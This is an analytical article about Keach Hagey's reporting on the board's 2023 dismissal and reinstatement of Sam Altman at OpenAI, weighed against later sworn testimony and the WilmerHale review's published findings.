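# Keach Hagey on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, the WilmerHale review and what followed

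## Hagey's reporting, OpenAI's structure and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business, which was by then worth about $80 billion. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The episode matters beyond OpenAI because the company was structured for this kind of situation, so that a board that owed nothing to investors could overrule the business.

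Much of what the public knows about the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman comes from Keach Hagey, who covers media and technology for the *Wall Street Journal*. Her biography of Altman came out a year before most of the people involved testified about the dismissal at a trial.

### Hagey and her sources

Hagey had covered a fight for control of a company before. According to Keen On America, a podcast whose host interviewed her about Altman, she led a team that reported on the power struggle inside the media company Viacom, and she wrote an earlier book about its owner, Sumner Redstone. She also worked on the Facebook Files, the *Journal*'s prize-winning investigation of Facebook.

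In *The Optimist*, Hagey (2025) follows Altman from his childhood in St. Louis to the dismissal and its aftermath. W. W. Norton published the book on 20 May 2025, and the *Journal* had printed an excerpt about the firing in late March. Norton cites more than 200 interviews. A bookseller's description gives a figure above 250, including interviews with Altman's family, friends, teachers, co-founders, colleagues and investors, and hours with Altman himself. Tim Wu, reviewing the book for the *New York Times*, called it critical even though it was written "with Altman's cooperation". That cooperation let Altman give Hagey his side, but it doesn't mean he endorsed the book.

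Most of the material on the firing comes from insiders' recollections. Many of them spoke to Hagey anonymously, so a reader often can't tell whether a scene comes from someone who was on the call or from someone who heard about it later. Sworn testimony differs mainly in that witnesses are named, risk prosecution for lying, and face questions from an opposing lawyer. It also has gaps, because lawyers object and instruct witnesses not to answer, and memories fade.

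A deposition by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, allows a small direct check on Hagey's reporting. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company and Altman over its turn towards profit. On 1 October 2025 lawyers in that case questioned Sutskever and read him sentences from Hagey's *Journal* article. He said that he had not spoken to her for it. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the balance of the board to shift so that Altman could go. Hagey had also written that he expected OpenAI's employees to cheer, but he said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but they suggest some extra caution about Hagey's reports of people's private thoughts, particularly when those people didn't talk to her.

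### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began as a charity with no owners. Under its December 2015 certificate of incorporation, it had no capital stock and did not exist "for the private gain of any person". That structure became awkward once the founders concluded they needed billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019 they created a subsidiary that could take investment, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI's charter stated its mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone. Every investor agreed in writing that the company's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

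The 2019 arrangement also allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the subsidiary at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. These rules help explain why a question about who owned an investment fund later became so serious.

Microsoft was by far OpenAI's most important outside backer. By November 2023 it had committed more than $10 billion but had no seat on the board, as The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* pointed out that month. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors, as shareholders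 in an ordinary company can.

Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, only the directors could elect or remove a director, with or without cause. The bylaws, which OpenAI sent to California's attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gave this power to the corporation's members, roughly the equivalent of shareholders in other corporations, and made the directors the only members. They could act without a meeting or notice if as many of them signed a written consent as would be needed to pass the motion at a full meeting. On a board of six, that meant four signatures.

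The same bylaws made it harder to dismiss an officer, such as the chief executive, without warning. Dismissal was ordinary board business, which the board could do without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing, and a special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director. A majority that wanted to surprise the chief executive could therefore first remove him and any ally as directors by written consent, then dismiss him as an officer with the unanimous written agreement of the remaining directors. This is a reading of the 2016 bylaws. OpenAI must have changed at least part of them before 2023, because they capped the board at seven and OpenAI listed eight directors in 2019.

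The Economist concluded that the board had always been "answerable only to itself". That is nearly true, but OpenAI was also a registered charity, and California's attorney general supervises charities.

At the beginning of 2023 the board had nine members. Three then resigned: Reid Hoffman, a venture investor; Shivon Zilis, an investor with close ties to Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that the departures came quickly and for different reasons. Nobody replaced them, which left six directors. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, worked at the company. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

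The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November were just enough for a majority on the six-member board, but they would have been one vote short when it had nine members. The three outsiders could not have dismissed him without Sutskever's vote. When the lawyers asked Sutskever what shift he had been waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam."

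Hagey told the hosts of a technology podcast that there had been a "year-long power struggle" over who should join the board. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a recap of that interview drafted by software and edited by people, adds that Altman often rejected other directors' candidates and put forward friends of his own. On this account, the board seats stayed empty because neither side would accept the other's candidates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, is more critical of Altman's tactics. He counts five Altman loyalists on the board of nine, even without Sutskever, and thinks Altman could easily have elected more while he had the votes. Mowshowitz openly sides with the directors who dismissed Altman, so his choice of who counted as a loyalist deserves some caution, but the vote count itself is right.

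### The case against Altman

Some of the directors' distrust was a year old by then. Toner testified in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis similarly said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release with no communication to directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner had no such tie to him and their accounts agree. Altman's statements about which safety approvals new models had received were also disputed.

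The OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested under OpenAI's name, came up in the summer of 2023. According to Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey's account in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, a director found out by chance that money from the fund was not going to the expected investors, and after months of unclear answers the board learned that Altman owned the fund himself. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another digest of the excerpt, reports that Altman said he did not benefit from it. According to Mowshowitz, he also described the ownership as temporary and a matter of tax.

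Altman's answer addresses only whether he profited from the fund, not whether he legally owned it. If he made nothing from it, the charge of self-enrichment is wrong. The directors' other complaint would still be valid, because they were responsible for policing conflicts of interest and their chief executive had not told them about an arrangement that plainly raised one. Altman had also told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. TWiT's recap treats the fund as especially awkward for that reason, though owning a fund that invests in other companies is not the same as owning a share of OpenAI.

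Help from inside the company turned distrust into a plan. In Hagey's account, as Al-Sibai relates it, Sutskever, who rarely called Toner, rang her and suggested, without explaining why, that she talk to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati complained to Toner about how Altman managed people. She said that after she criticised him, he brought a human resources representative to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share her feedback with the board. Brockman nominally reported to her but went directly to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed.

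Sutskever then told Toner his own grievances. Altman had promised him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they would direct OpenAI's research. Altman had also told him that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz thinks this alone was enough to justify dismissing Altman, since it amounted to deceiving one director about another to get rid of a third. In his deposition, however, Sutskever said he thought the article, which he remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and he admitted that he had at one point supported Toner's departure himself.

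### The Sutskever memo

The three outside directors asked for proof. Sutskever believed the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page document and on its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a self-deleting email, because he feared a leak. Asked why he had kept it from Altman, he said Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with the directors. He wrote a second memo about Brockman.

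Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had gathered the proof over about a year. In the deposition, he had said only that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and that "planning" was the wrong word while removal wasn't feasible. Either way, the idea of removing Altman predated the discovery about the fund.

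Most of the screenshots in the memo, perhaps all of them, came from Murati, as did some of the claims that had no screenshot behind them. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several of the other people he named, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

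None of this shows that the allegations were false. Screenshots are better evidence than memory, and Sutskever had a financial interest in not damaging OpenAI, since he told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion. But the memo, Hagey's narrative and parts of the later testimony all rely on Murati, so when they agree about an incident that only she witnessed, they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. At the trial, Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered under oath that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

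In November 2023 many observers assumed that the quarrel was about the dangers of AI. Keen On America's summary of the interview with Hagey keeps some of that reading, describing tension between Altman's commercial approach and a faction close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Mowshowitz rejects this explanation outright and says that Hagey's own reporting refutes it. The specific complaints mostly support him. They concern what Altman told people and how he treated them, and safety comes up chiefly as one of the subjects on which directors thought he had misinformed them. But a board responsible for overseeing a dangerous technology would naturally mind being misinformed about safety more than most boards would, so the two explanations are more closely related than Mowshowitz suggests.

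### The vote

On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo met on a video call and voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. Al-Sibai writes that the three outside directors told Sutskever they had worried that Altman had sent him as a spy to test their loyalty.

The directors told Altman the next day, also by video call. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had heard only a few minutes earlier. OpenAI then published a short statement saying that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and no longer had confidence in him. The statement did not mention the fund, the memo or any other example. On Mowshowitz's reading of Hagey, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. They had just made her interim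 chief executive without telling her why they were firing Altman.

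## How Altman returned and why three directors left

### Legal authority and bargaining power

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they had the legal authority to keep him out. Staff, Microsoft and other investors had no vote. In an interview at Davos two months later, Altman acknowledged that the board "did have all of the power there" (Fortune, 2024).

Bargaining power depends on what each side can do if talks fail, and on how much that would hurt the other side. The directors controlled a company whose value lay mostly in its researchers and in the computing power it got from Microsoft. The researchers could resign and Microsoft could hire them. Because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, the researchers could probably have continued much of the same work there. The directors could refuse indefinitely to take Altman back, but they risked governing a company with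 almost no staff.

Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, which left four directors. After Sutskever changed sides on the Monday, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still outnumbered him three to one, but they gave in anyway.

### 17 and 18 November

Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November, as did Pachocki and two other researchers. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman ringing employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, but it fits how quickly opinion inside the company turned against the board.

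The directors had counted on Murati, their interim chief executive, to keep the company together. Instead, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on Hagey's excerpt, she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the dismissal or resign, or the whole executive team would quit. The directors still did not give their reasons, but the executives did not quit, and on Sunday they were in the building negotiating for Altman's return.

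The directors' silence towards the public and the staff makes some sense if they were protecting Murati as their source. Mowshowitz points out that this motive doesn't explain why they couldn't give their reasons to Murati herself. She may also have known more than her demand for an explanation implies. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had probably shown her his finished memo, though he had no definite memory of doing so.

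Murati's testimony makes her conduct less contradictory than it looks. In a recording that the court heard in May 2026, she said that Altman told people opposite things and was at times deceptive. She also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reported. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. She may have complained to the board because she wanted it to restrain Altman, not remove him.

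Transformer's *Book Review* credits Hagey's *The Optimist* with showing that Murati and Sutskever, rather than the outside directors, instigated the move against Altman. This is right about Sutskever, who testified that he thought termination was appropriate. The testimony supports a weaker claim about Murati, which is that she supplied complaints and screenshots and other people concluded that Altman should be fired. Transformer adds that Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published at the same time, corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. This is reassuring, although the two reporters may have talked to some of the same insiders.

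On Saturday morning some of the directors called Altman. He later said at Davos that until then he had not seriously thought about coming back. The press reported that day that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but it then missed the deadline to complete the agreement. Investors, including Microsoft, were already pushing for his reinstatement and had drawn up a list of possible new directors.

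If those reports were accurate, the board nearly conceded on the second day. That was before the staff letter and Microsoft's public job offers, so neither can fully explain Altman's return. But the reports relied on leaks from a negotiation, and Altman's side had an obvious interest in making his return look inevitable.

### The talks with Anthropic

The directors also looked for ways to keep OpenAI going without Altman, including a merger with Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever testified that the idea came up on the Saturday or Sunday, and that Anthropic's leaders would have taken over the merged company. He didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

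The directors discussed it on a call with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, his sister Daniela and at least one other person. Sutskever remembered the Anthropic side as excited but worried about practical obstacles, which he could not name. The talks lasted "extremely briefly". Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Press reports in 2023 had said only that Dario Amodei refused.

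Toner later confirmed part of this in court. She said the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to trial notes by the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto. So the talks took place, but the claim that Toner was the keenest rests on Sutskever's memory. He made the claim while being questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, who had just asked him about Toner's connections to people at Anthropic.

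Sutskever also described a meeting from those days between the directors and the executives. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembered her wording as even blunter.

Her answer has a basis in OpenAI's structure, though many people would find it shocking. The directors' job was to see that advanced AI benefited everyone, and a company could conceivably be so dangerous or so badly led that the world would be better off without it. Sutskever accepted this for "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but his answer at that moment was "definitely 'No'". The executives' threat could work only on directors who thought the mission depended on OpenAI's survival, and Sutskever was one of them.

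### 19 November

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Nadella mediated. Murati was by then openly working for their return, along with Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Altman's side wanted a new board and a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. Altman reportedly insisted that every director who had supported his removal leave.

The talks failed, and the directors looked for another chief executive. At least two technology executives reportedly turned them down before Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, accepted and became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a text message that emerged at the trial, Murati told Altman that the "new guy is rando twitch guy" and that she was hoping Nadella could help undo it, The Verge reported.

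In a statement that evening the board defended its decision as "the only path" for OpenAI's mission. It said that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This went a little further than Friday's announcement but again gave no example. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's statement. Her messages from the time support her later claim that she wanted Altman back. She might have written to Altman to make peace with a man who looked likely to win, but her messages to Nadella also suggest that she wanted Altman to return.

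Shear promised to investigate the dismissal. Dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing that they would resign.

### Microsoft's part

Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Nadella's lawyers had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them all, according to The American Bazaar's account of his testimony. Microsoft estimated that hiring them and matching their pay and shares could cost nearly $25 billion.

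Nadella told the court that he asked the directors for specifics but never got a clear answer. He called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. He feared that employees would leave en masse, and he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer called Nadella "instrumental" in both the reinstatement and the choice of the new board. According to People Matters, McCauley had testified that Nadella appeared interested in restoring the previous leadership.

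These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nadella may never have made a demand, but he didn't need to, because his offer of jobs to everyone made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave, and the directors could see that. Microsoft also had good reason to prefer Altman back at OpenAI, since it had already invested $13 billion in the company and would otherwise have to spend $25 billion reassembling it. On the Monday, Nadella said publicly that OpenAI's governance would have to change but left open whether Microsoft wanted board seats, as Jones reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (2023).

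### The staff letter

Employees published their letter on Monday 20 November, after Microsoft's announcement. They threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him. Murati and Sutskever both signed. NPR (2023) reported more than 700 signatures. The usual final count is 745 out of about 770 employees, or 97%, which agrees with the "97%/98%" that Altman remembered at Davos. TWiT's recap of its interview with Hagey gives 770 signers, but that is the size of the whole staff, and none of the recap's quotes from her include the number.

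Hagey attributes the letter largely to employees' financial interests. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, which would let employees sell their shares to investors at a set price. "The employees were looking at millions of dollars each," she said in the interview. Altman had the relationships with investors, so "they figured our equity is worthless if Sam leaves".

The figures make this plausible. OpenAI was valued at $29 billion in April 2023, and by September it was exploring a tender offer at $80 billion to $90 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Later reports put the valuation at $86 billion, and Hagey used $90 billion. Employees could sell their shares for cash at around three times the April valuation. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

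But Hagey is describing what hundreds of people "figured", and several signers whose reasons are public gave different ones. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). In his deposition he said he had not been worried about his shares on the Saturday after the dismissal, but his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth, so his answer is hard to assess.

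Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared a move to Microsoft. Although the letter threatened that its signers would go there, she signed in the hope that nobody would have to. She also told the court that the new directors' lack of "the same kind of safety experience" concerned her, so her signature was not an endorsement of a change in how the board approached safety.

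Loyalty and fear probably played a part too. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president who was with Altman at Davos, said that employees believed his return was the "right thing". Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Both women had taken sides, but both motives could easily have been present among the staff. When most of their colleagues have signed a public letter, people who don't sign stand out, and signing carries little risk.

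We can't tell from the number of signatures which motive mattered most. Hagey's explanation still accounts well for the letter's near-unanimity, because the tender offer gave even people with no particular opinion of Altman a reason to sign. The motives also overlap, since employees who cared about the mission and employees who cared about selling shares could both believe that OpenAI would collapse without him. The directors had given neither group a reason to think that dismissing Altman was worth that risk.

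### The reinstatement deal

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November. Altman got his job back, Brockman also returned to the company, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

In exchange, Altman dropped several of his demands. D'Angelo kept his seat, so Altman did not get rid of everyone who had voted against him. Neither Altman nor Brockman rejoined the board. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct instead of a statement clearing him. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft had wanted a seat but did not get one.

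On paper, this looks like a compromise. The outgoing directors kept Altman off the board that was to supervise him, and D'Angelo, who had probably asked for the Sutskever memo, stayed on the board. But Taylor had reportedly been on the investors' list of candidates since the weekend.

Altman's concession was also easier to reverse than Toner's and McCauley's. The new board could give him back his seat whenever it chose, and it did so in March 2024. For Toner or McCauley to return, the board would have had to elect them again, probably over its chief executive's objections. The departing directors' gains depended almost entirely on how their successors acted.

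### Why Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left

Of the three directors who left when Altman returned, Toner faced the most direct pressure. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that an OpenAI lawyer, whom she did not name, had warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duty (a director's legal duty of care and loyalty) if she did not resign immediately and Altman's dismissal brought the company down. Fortune (2023) described this as an attempt to pressure her into reversing her decision, and Toner called it intimidation.

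The lawyer's warning was weaker than it sounded. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, so causing its collapse would be hard to defend. Toner was a director of a nonprofit and owed her duty to its mission. The lawyer would have needed to show that OpenAI's collapse would harm that mission, and Toner disagreed with the executives about this. Her duty also required care, however, and a director who had ignored a serious risk of collapse could not have defended herself just by citing the mission. The warning alone did not make Toner leave. She stayed until the board had an agreement that included an investigation and kept Altman off the board.

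McCauley resigned after Altman's reinstatement, and her testimony suggests why staying would have made little sense. She had believed in OpenAI's structure because it was built "to resist pressure from investors". But the structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed, and she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported. With Altman back, she would have been supervising a CEO whose word she doubted and who knew she had tried to remove him.

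Sutskever lost his seat even though he had switched to supporting Altman. Three days after the dismissal, he signed the staff letter and publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions. He then voted for Altman's return, according to Wang. He seems to have regretted the consequences, since he did not withdraw what he had written about Altman. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer in 2025, he said he had learned no facts that changed his view of one accusation, that Altman had misreported legal advice on a safety review.

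Ilya Sutskever kept his job at OpenAI by supporting Altman's reinstatement, but he lost his board seat. He was still at the company in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and left that May to found his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.

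## What the WilmerHale review found and left unanswered

Altman had agreed to an investigation as part of the reinstatement deal. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new directors hired WilmerHale, a large American law firm, to carry it out. OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024 that the review was complete, and it published a summary of a few paragraphs. The company has released no other account of what the lawyers concluded.

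WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. The review covered Altman's dismissal as chief executive and his and Brockman's removal from the board. The lawyers also examined complaints about management and governance that had reached the 2023 board, as well as other issues they found themselves. They briefed the special committee several times.

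### The findings and the new board's response

The lawyers' main finding was that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led to his dismissal. They concluded that the directors' public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the decision and the reasons for it. That statement accused Altman of not being consistently candid, so the finding means that this was the directors' real reason for dismissing him, though not necessarily that they were right about him.

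WilmerHale also found that the board had not dismissed Altman over product safety and security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The directors had expected his dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

The lawyers were more critical of the directors' procedure. They found that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. This is hard to reconcile with the directors' claim in November that they had followed a "deliberative review process". Toner later said that they had discussed Altman for weeks, so they probably did deliberate at length. But they did so among themselves, and Sutskever had not checked with several of the people he named in his memo.

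Finally, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board said it had full confidence in both. Altman got his board seat back. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported that Brockman would rejoin too, but OpenAI announced only Altman's return. Three new directors joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. With Altman, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the board now had seven members.

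OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and several new board committees, including one on the company's mission. The conflict-of-interest policy relates to the kind of problem the OpenAI Startup Fund had posed, but the published summary does not mention the fund.

Mowshowitz, who covered the announcement on his blog thezvi, was unimpressed by the appointments. As far as he could tell, none of the three had technical knowledge of AI or had ever expressed a view on its dangers, so nobody except Altman could judge Altman's technical claims. He conceded that they had no known strong ties to Altman and had the public standing the old board had lacked.

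### Discretion, duty and deception

WilmerHale found that the directors were free to dismiss Altman but not obliged to. Neither finding settles whether he had deceived them, and the published summary contains no finding on that question.

Neither finding that OpenAI published sets a demanding standard. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in him, so the directors didn't need to prove a lie to act within their discretion. Conduct would have to be extreme to leave a board no choice but to dismiss him. Both findings could still hold if a chief executive had misled his directors several times, because one reasonable board might dismiss him while another might reprimand him and watch him more closely.

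Much of the press coverage left out this distinction. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the investigation had "found no wrongdoing". Gerut took the outcome to mean that the board should not have fired Altman. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) was equally unqualified, but the first sentence reported only that he was cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Even Mowshowitz, who thought the review was a sham, wrote that it had found "no wrongdoing anywhere".

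The *Washington Post*, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, reported that OpenAI said the lawyers had found no problems with its product safety, finances or statements to investors. In its published summary, OpenAI had claimed only that these subjects did not motivate the directors. The difference mattered because the Securities and Exchange Commission was then investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

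Some readers have nonetheless inferred from the words "did not mandate removal" that WilmerHale found no lies, because they think lying to a board would surely mandate removal. Mowshowitz starts from nearly the same premise but concludes that the directors had to dismiss Altman. After reading Hagey's excerpt, he wrote in *OpenAI #12* that either they had a fiduciary duty to do so or they were "outright lying about what happened", and he believes their account.

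Both arguments assume that a board must dismiss a chief executive who lies to it, which is doubtful. Fiduciary duty requires directors to take credible evidence of deception seriously, but it rarely requires one particular response. OpenAI's directors could instead have demanded written reports, limited Altman's powers or planned a slower succession. Mowshowitz also leaves out the possibility that the directors were honest but mistaken, which is plausible because much of their evidence was second-hand. The finding on removal is therefore very weak evidence about whether Altman lied.

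Mowshowitz's case is strongest on the allegation about McCauley and Toner because, if it is true, Altman was interfering with the board that supervised him. But people familiar with the directors' discussions had given the *Wall Street Journal* a milder version, in which Altman left one director with a misleading impression of what another thought.

On the day OpenAI published the summary, Altman wrote that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". Mowshowitz takes the director to be Toner, which is almost certainly right. The apology supports the claim that Altman was in conflict with her, but in it he does not admit that he misquoted McCauley.

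WilmerHale's lawyers had heard the accusation of deception. Toner and McCauley responded to the review with a joint statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted. They said they had told the investigators that nobody should accept "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight". The published wording doesn't show whether the lawyers rejected what the two women told them, or accepted some of it and judged it too minor to require dismissal.

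Toner gave more detail in a May 2024 podcast interview, where she said "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. For example, she said he had given false information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. She conceded that Altman could always explain any single incident, but said the accumulation of incidents had destroyed the directors' trust.

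Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", and repeated WilmerHale's list of subjects that had not caused the dismissal. The list did not include statements to the board, so it didn't rebut Toner's central complaint, which was about what Altman had told the directors.

### Safety and what the directors were told

Safety was on the list, and Taylor and Summers later wrote in *The Economist* that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made Altman's replacement necessary. Three of the incidents Hagey describes can be used to test this claim. They all involve safety approvals and the joint safety board, a group of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that was meant to approve model releases.

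According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to release. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If both claims are accurate, Altman gave the board false information about a safety check, though he may have been careless rather than dishonest.

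In the second incident, Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. According to an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, McCauley found out when an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the reporters that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

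Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. That is a more serious charge than the one in the digest of Hagey's excerpt or in the *New Yorker* passages, where Altman's fault is that he kept the information from the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the test, a deployment in India, among the red flags that led to his dismissal.

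In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, Altman allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the joint safety board. The company's head lawyer denied having said so. Mowshowitz thinks it may have been reasonable to skip the review, and objects only to Altman allegedly misrepresenting the lawyer's position. If this account is true, Altman misled an executive in this case. The directors learned of the allegation through material that Sutskever had collected, largely from Murati.

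No director in these accounts argues that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release. A director could have thought all three enhancements harmless and still have stopped trusting a chief executive who misstated which ones had approval. WilmerHale's finding may be correct as worded, because distrust of what Altman said about safety checks differs from worry about a product.

The difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because part-time directors can't test a model themselves and depend on accurate reports of whether the people responsible have tested it. Sutskever connected the two explicitly. According to Farrow and Marantz, he had concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", and Wang reported that he gave the court a similar reason in May 2026. The other three directors needed his vote. Taylor and Summers's phrase "any kind of AI safety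 concern" is much broader than "product safety". If they meant that safety played no part in the decision, Sutskever's evidence counts against that claim.

### Altman's answer under oath

Altman gave his fullest reply at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. California Insider reported that he felt badly for "the misunderstandings" and insisted that deception "was never my intent". He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". The Daily Journal reported that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie.

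His denial concerns his intentions, so it leaves open whether the directors received false information. A misunderstanding could plausibly explain the three enhancements, since a busy chief executive might well confuse what a committee had approved with what it was about to approve. It is harder to see how he could have accidentally told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner gone, unless the *Journal*'s milder version is right.

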